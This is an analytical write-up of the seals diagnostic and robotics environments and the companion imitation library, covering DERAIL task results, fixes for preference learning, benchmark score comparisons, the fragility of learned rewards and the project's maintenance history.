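Three implementations of GAIL performed differently on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm-. The versions from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, a collection of reinforcement learning code, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm-. A version by Justin Fu did the reverse. This pattern would result if the reward were always positive in the first two versions and always negative in Fu's. Someone who tested only on EarlyTerm+ or Hopper would have ranked Fu's version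 last for a reason unrelated to imitation.

Preference learning varied between expert and random performance from one seed to the next. The implementation compared clips of equal length, and every step in EarlyTerm earns the same reward, so every comparison was a tie and the reward model kept its random starting values. If those values favored staying in the episode, the run reached expert performance on EarlyTerm+.

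### Branching and InitShift: what each kind of data leaves out

Branching has ten forks with two options each. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end, and only the complete path earns a reward. A random policy succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Algorithms that learned from demonstrations mostly did well, since they only had to copy the path. DRLHP had to find the goal itself, and many of its runs failed. Comparing two failed attempts gave it no information because both returned zero. If it had acted at random throughout its 50,000 episodes, it would have reached the goal about 49 times, and only some of those episodes would have entered a comparison. According to Freire and colleagues, the reward model needs several of these successful episodes in its comparisons before its output changes much.

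In InitShift, the learner starts in a different state from the expert. The environment is a tree whose root, state 0, leads to states 1 and 2. From state 1, action 0 leads to a leaf worth +1 and action 1 to a leaf worth −1. State 2 leads to leaves worth −1 and +2. The expert starts at the root and always reaches the +2 leaf by choosing action 1 twice. The learner starts in state 1, which no demonstration passes through, so the demonstrations don't show which of its leaves is better.

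Every algorithm that relied on demonstrations failed. Those that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random, because the expert had only ever used action 1 and the learned reward favored it everywhere. Those that learned a reward based on the state alone scored close to random. Only DRLHP succeeded, because it could compare the learner's own attempts from state 1.

Gleave and Toyer describe the general problem that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and some of them differ on the best action only in states the expert never visited. Comparisons can settle those cases, but they require more mental effort from the person making them. A program made the comparisons in the experiment, so they took no human effort and contained no mistakes.

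The InitShift result is better evidence about where training data should come from than about whether comparisons are generally better than demonstrations. Of the methods tested, only DRLHP received data about the learner's starting point. Demonstrations from state 1 would also have solved the task, and DAgger, which Freire and colleagues did not test, would have obtained them.

The weakness also appears in richer environments. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* presents a suite that varies the setting between demonstration and test, and reports that existing imitation algorithms overfit significantly to the context of the demonstrations.

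### Cloning, noise and differences between implementations

Behavioural cloning scored close to either the expert or a random policy, and its results varied little between seeds. It matched or nearly matched the expert on NoisyObs, LargestSum and ProcGoal, but scored close to random on Parabola and Sort.

LargestSum suits behavioral cloning particularly well. Each episode lasts one step, so small errors cannot compound, and predicting the expert's action is an ordinary classification problem. Most of the other algorithms performed worse than the expert on this task, which suggests that adversarial training and reinforcement learning made an easy problem harder.

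For Parabola and Sort, Freire and colleagues conjecture that reward learning generalises better to new states because it favours goal-directed behaviour. ProcGoal doesn't easily fit this explanation, since it also requires generalisation and cloning solved it. They suggest that its discrete states and actions may have helped cloning. The Parabola result has another possible cause, which the experiment can't distinguish from the first. The agent starts on the curve and an optimal expert never leaves it, so the demonstrations contain no example of returning to it.

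Implementations of the same algorithm also performed differently on tasks where termination played no part. The Stable Baselines version of GAIL scored well below the other two on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. The imitation library's version of AIRL was near the expert on Parabola, while Fu's did worse than random. On ProcGoal, however, Fu's version scored higher. A published ranking of GAIL against AIRL could therefore depend on which implementations the researchers used.

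The choice of inputs to the reward model also affected performance, but matching the inputs of the true reward did not always help. In LargestSum, the true reward depends on the action, and versions of AIRL and DRLHP whose reward ignored the action did poorly. The true reward in Sort doesn't depend directly on the action, and DRLHP without actions scored highest there among the algorithms that learned from demonstrations or comparisons. AIRL, however, did better on Sort when its reward included the action. Such a reward can score the right swap directly, which makes planning easier. Even with the true reward, PPO failed to reach expert level on Sort in some seeds, so a low score there may reflect a failure of reinforcement learning rather than reward learning.

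### Repairing preference learning

Freire and colleagues then used the suite to investigate why DRLHP's results varied so much between seeds. They suspected that its comparisons were too similar. The clips come from the policy in training, which is trained to maximize the reward learned so far. If the policy reaches a good state that no clip has shown before, the reward model's output there is arbitrary, and probably lower than for a mediocre state that earlier comparisons favored. Training then steers the policy away from the good state, so no further clips show it and the mistake goes uncorrected.

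An experiment with NoisyObs supported the same conclusion. The researchers varied how many random numbers the observation contained, using a 7 × 7 grid, 24 seeds and 3 million training steps. The mean return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500, although one would expect more noise to make the task harder. With 5, the runs varied widely, and with 500, even the best runs did badly. Their explanation is that a moderate amount of noise kept the policy from settling too early, while a large amount hid the true reward.

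They tried three changes on the whole suite.

- **Slower policy training.** A lower learning rate keeps the policy's behaviour varied for longer. This improved Branching only modestly.
- **10% random actions.** When collecting clips for comparison, the policy acts at random a tenth of the time. In Branching, a policy that has settled on the wrong option at a fork will still take the right one in 5% of visits. This version gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or well above the original's on every task.
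- **An exploration bonus.** The policy earns extra reward for state-action pairs that are rare in the comparisons. A network learns to predict the outputs of a second, fixed random network, using only the clips submitted for comparison, and its prediction error serves as the bonus because the error is large for unfamiliar inputs. Branching improved, but Parabola and ProcGoal did badly, probably because their state spaces are so large that the agent kept exploring instead of pursuing the goal.

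All three raised the scores on NoisyObs. The random actions and the bonus also helped considerably on LargestSum, where more varied behaviour probably gave the reward model a more even mix of right and wrong answers.

The exploration bonus would have looked like a clear improvement if the researchers had tested it only on Branching, but ProcGoal revealed a drawback. In a large benchmark, the two effects might have cancelled out in a single score. The case study is good evidence that the suite helps with debugging, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct, because the researchers measured returns and not how varied the comparisons were. They also tested the fixes on the tasks that had revealed the fault, not on a robot or an Atari game.

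### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Synthetic data remove most of what makes learning from people difficult. Human demonstrators make mistakes, and people who compare clips contradict themselves. Causal-entropy methods handle imperfect demonstrations by treating suboptimal actions as random errors. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, but the experiment didn't test it because the experts were optimal. The experiment also used 500,000 steps of expert data, so it couldn't measure how well the algorithms perform when demonstrations are scarce.

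The DERAIL scores come from 2020 code, and those for GAIL and AIRL come from an early version of the imitation library. Gleave and colleagues later described a version with a test suite that covers 98% of its code. The library also now blocks variable-horizon training by default. This has changed EarlyTerm's purpose, since users must override the block before they can run GAIL on the task.

Freire and colleagues hoped that an algorithm that passed every task would do well in general, but they did not check whether scores on the suite predict scores on larger tasks. Their results could not have answered this question, because no algorithm for learning from people passed every task. Learners that use only the expert's demonstrations can pass InitShift only by luck, and DRLHP failed on EarlyTerm.

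The case for the suite rests on an analogy with software testing. A unit test checks one small part of a program. It is less realistic than a test of the whole program, but it is fast and reliable, and when it fails, the programmer knows where to look. The diagnostic tasks are meant to complement complex benchmarks in the same way. If a version of GAIL stays in a three-state loop when leaving would earn more reward, researchers have good reason to distrust its scores wherever episodes vary in length. Passing the tasks is much weaker evidence that an algorithm works, since a program can pass all its unit tests and still break when the parts run together.

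CliffWorld, a later example, shows how a learner can get a perfect score with the wrong reward. The maintainers moved it from the imitation library into seals in version 0.1.4, according to HumanCompatibleAI's release notes. It is a small grid in which only the top row gives a reward, with the largest in the right-hand corner, and a wind pushes the agent upward with probability 0.3 at each step. The imitation library's tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* runs the causal method on a 4 × 7 grid for 40 steps, with a reward model that receives only the agent's coordinates.

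The expert's mean return was 325. A linear reward model reached only 116, because no linear function of the coordinates fits the true reward. A small neural network matched the expert, even when it learned from only ten demonstrations. But its learned reward was quite different from the true one. It rated squares below the top row almost as highly as those in it, since the wind would soon carry the agent up anyway. This error doesn't lower the return while the wind blows, but if the wind stopped, the learned reward would give the agent little incentive to climb.

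## The imitation library and the use of seals in research

seals contains tasks but no learning algorithms. Those come from its companion library, imitation. A typical experiment records a trained expert in a seals environment and trains one of the library's algorithms on the recording.

### Seven algorithms in one library

When Gleave and colleagues described the library in November 2022, it had seven algorithms: BC, DAgger, GAIL, AIRL, DRLHP, maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and a simple baseline that bases its reward on an estimate of how densely the demonstrations cover each region. Later versions add soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the learner takes.

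Steven Wang was the main developer of the original TensorFlow code. Scott Emmons led the move to PyTorch and Stable Baselines3. Stable Baselines3 has since dropped its own imitation learning code and refers users to the imitation library.

GAIL and AIRL share a trainer that contains most of the training logic, and each algorithm adds only its own discriminator. Users can combine either one with any of the seven reinforcement learning algorithms in Stable Baselines3. The shared code is useful because the 2020 DERAIL experiments found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm. If GAIL outscores AIRL in this library, the cause is probably the discriminator or the settings rather than unrelated implementation differences.

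### The horizon check

Training GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP on a variable-horizon task raises an error, because the end of an episode can reveal the reward. A user can override the error by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`, but the developers don't support such runs. According to imitation's documentation, they also won't tune the algorithms for variable-horizon tasks, since better scores there "would not represent real progress".

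The documentation gives three cases in which the override may be appropriate. A researcher may want to measure the bias by comparing fixed and variable horizons, which the EarlyTerm tasks are designed for. A programmer may need to unit-test whether the code still runs on variable-horizon tasks. Or the task may be like the Rubik's cube example, where the stopping rule reveals only a trivial part of the problem.

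BC and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single steps. The stopping rule can still affect DAgger, because the learner's behaviour determines which states the expert labels. If an early policy falls at step 100 of a 1,000-step Hopper episode, the robot is on the ground for the remaining 900 steps. The expert may label those states poorly because it rarely falls. In ordinary Hopper, the episode would end at the fall and those states would never enter the data. This could lower DAgger's score on the seals version, though it isn't a reward leak.

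### Two benchmarks on the same five robots

Gleave and colleagues tested four of the seven algorithms on five seals robots, with five random seeds for each combination and about 50 trajectories per run. On Ant, a random policy had a mean return of −356, the expert 2,408 and GAIL 2,126. GAIL's normalised return is therefore

(2126 + 356)/(2408 + 356) = 2482/2764 = 0.90.

imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives results from a later benchmark, with ten runs for each combination on version 1 of the same environments. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from the mean returns published in 2022 and the second from the later benchmark.

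| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 1.01 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| AIRL | 0.09 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.63 | 1.02 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.28 / 0.46 |
| BC | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| DAgger | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.19 / 1.02 | 0.19 / 1.01 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

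Most of the 2022 scores were close to the expert's. The clear failures were AIRL on Ant and Walker2d, and DAgger on Hopper. Gleave and colleagues point out that the original AIRL paper reported good results on Ant but used a custom version of the robot. The original papers hadn't tested AIRL on Walker2d or DAgger on Hopper, so the algorithms may simply do badly there.

The later results make the explanation for Ant less convincing, because AIRL nearly matched the expert on a version of the standard robot. AIRL did worse than before on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.41, so some runs must have gone very badly. The environment version and at least some of the experts changed between the two benchmarks, so it is hard to say why AIRL's results differ so much. Citing either set as AIRL's true level of performance would be unwise.

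DAgger's recovery on Hopper is less impressive than it looks. The expert in HumanCompatibleAI's *ppo-seals-Hopper-v1* has a mean return of 203, against 2,631 for the 2022 expert, and the later benchmark's figures imply that its expert was about as weak. DAgger's "failed" runs in 2022 had a mean return of 442, more than twice that of the version 1 expert. Even a Hopper that stood still all episode would normally get about 1,000. Unless version 1 changed the reward, its expert probably spends most of the episode on the ground, and a score near 1 means only that the learner matched a poor expert.

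DAgger's scores above 1 on HalfCheetah should also be read with care. An imitator can beat the expert by averaging out random noise in the expert's actions, but BC averages in the same way and only matched the expert in 2022. In the later benchmark, DAgger seems to have a different baseline from the other algorithms, since its mean return of 1,615 is scored as 1.02 while GAIL's 1,595 is scored as 0.96. On the scale that fits the other three algorithms, DAgger would score about 0.97.

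In the later benchmark, BC, a simple supervised method, averages 0.93, and GAIL, an adversarial one, averages 0.94. The robot tasks therefore do little to separate the two methods with these experts and this amount of data. Neither benchmark includes DRLHP, so the library's published robot scores don't measure learning from comparisons.

### Learned rewards that fail to train a second agent

The scores for GAIL and AIRL measure a policy that trained alongside the learned reward. They don't show whether the reward could be used to train a new policy from scratch, though such retraining is one of the main reasons to learn a reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested such retraining in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using the seals version of HalfCheetah and imitation's code for preference comparisons.

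Each run used 2,000 comparisons between clips of 50 steps, spread over 50 rounds. A program stood in for the human judge. If the true returns of two clips were R₁ and R₂, it preferred the first with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

Suppose one clip averages a reward of 3.0 per step and the other 2.9. Over 50 steps their returns differ by 5, and the program picks the better clip 99.3% of the time. It makes few mistakes unless the clips have almost equal returns.

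The sampler is the policy that produces the clips. After reward learning, the researchers froze the reward model and used it to train a "relearner", a new policy with random starting weights. They varied the sampler's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then five relearners on each reward model.

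More training raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearners'. McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of clips. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips in the dataset they examined showed a cheetah that already ran well, while with 1 million the clips covered a much wider range of rewards. A reward model trained mostly on good running may be poor at ranking an untrained agent's clumsy attempts. They argue that a method whose reward works only for the original sampler is learning a policy with the reward function as an aid, rather than learning a reward function.

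McKinney and colleagues chose the seals version because its observation includes the robot's position, so a missing input can't explain the failures. But adding the position may have introduced a different problem. Most clips of a well-trained cheetah come from far down the track, whereas a relearner starts near zero and stays there until it learns to run. The reward model was trained on few examples from near the start, and even fewer of bad running there. McKinney and colleagues report no runs on ordinary HalfCheetah, which would have helped to separate this effect from the one they propose.

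The same paper includes experiments that use imitation without seals. In one, an agent in a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms earns reward for staying in the inner room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. They attribute the difference to single networks sometimes giving very high reward to squares the sampler rarely visited, an error that averaging reduces. In a smaller grid, extra sampler training didn't noticeably hurt the relearners, so the HalfCheetah result doesn't hold in every environment.

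McKinney and Yawen Duan did this work as interns at CHAI, and Gleave is a co-author. The paper is good evidence that seals can help answer a research question, but it isn't an example of independent adoption.

### What most researchers use

Published experiments on seals by people unconnected to its developers are hard to find. The imitation library has a wider audience. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) recommends it to students as a practical resource. The library's users don't necessarily use seals, since the library's algorithms run on any fixed-horizon task with a Gym-style interface.

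Recent papers mostly use the ordinary tasks. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares its method with GAIL, AIRL and BC on four MuJoCo environments it describes as standard: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour* (2026) uses Hopper-v4 and HalfCheetah-v4. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses Gym's Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) uses five MuJoCo robots and four other robotics tasks.

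The simplest leaky tasks are also still in use. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) lists CartPole as the most common discrete-action task in the imitation learning literature, followed by MountainCar and Atari games. The survey recommends CartPole only as an initial check. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* includes CartPole with its usual stopping rule, which ends the episode if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

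These papers are examples, not a count of the field, but they show that seals hasn't become the standard way to fix episode length. Results don't necessarily contain a leak just because the task has an ordinary name. HalfCheetah already has a fixed horizon, and researchers can fix the length of other tasks in their own code, as Chirra and colleagues did for MuJoCo.

Researchers probably use the ordinary robot environments instead of seals partly because demonstrations for them already exist. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* takes its demonstrations from D4RL, a public collection recorded in the ordinary environments, and *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* reuses demonstrations from earlier papers. Anyone who switches to seals has to find or record new ones.

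The seals developers have tried to make this easier by publishing trained experts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The profile *Maximilian Ernestus*, which belongs to one of the imitation developers, lists policies for CartPole and six robots. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's account also has experts, including *sac-seals-Humanoid-v1* and *ppo-seals-Ant-v0*, the second of which comes with recorded runs. The weak Hopper expert is a reason to check a policy's return before using it as a demonstrator.

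### Releases, upkeep and FAR AI

According to HumanCompatibleAI's release notes, version 0.1.1 added a set of diagnostic tasks, version 0.1.3 added the Atari games, and version 0.1.4 added CliffWorld. Version 0.2, released in 2023, added score masking and the optional padding step between games, and moved the suite to Gymnasium. The hotfix for Python 3.9 that followed was still the latest release in November 2025.

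The last code push to the seals repository was on 19 September 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. When Ecosyste.ms last updated its record, in June 2025, the repository had 46 stars and 7 forks, a small following for a benchmark. The project description still called seals an "early beta" under active development.

In early 2024 Ernestus reported that seals did not work with version 3.1.1 of the MuJoCo simulator, then the newest, and the issue was still open when Ecosyste.ms copied the issue list later that year. Without a fix, researchers may have to install an older version of MuJoCo to run the robot tasks. Ernestus had opened five of the six most recent issues in the copied list, so by then upkeep depended heavily on one person.

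imitation was much busier in 2022, when its developers approved 103 code changes in six months. Much of that work came from FAR AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation that Gleave co-founded that year. Six of the ten authors of the 2022 paper listed it as an affiliation, three of them alongside Berkeley. Mohammad Taufeeque of FAR AI ran the benchmark and automated the release process for seals. Juan Rocamonde, also of FAR AI, moved CliffWorld into the suite and reviewed the change to AutoResetWrapper. Both repositories nevertheless stayed under CHAI's name.

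The lack of updates matters less for the robot environments than for the rest of the suite. Gymnasium has settings that turn off early termination and add position to the observation, so a researcher can recreate most of them without installing seals. The diagnostic tasks and the Atari wrappers have no such substitute and depend on someone maintaining the code.
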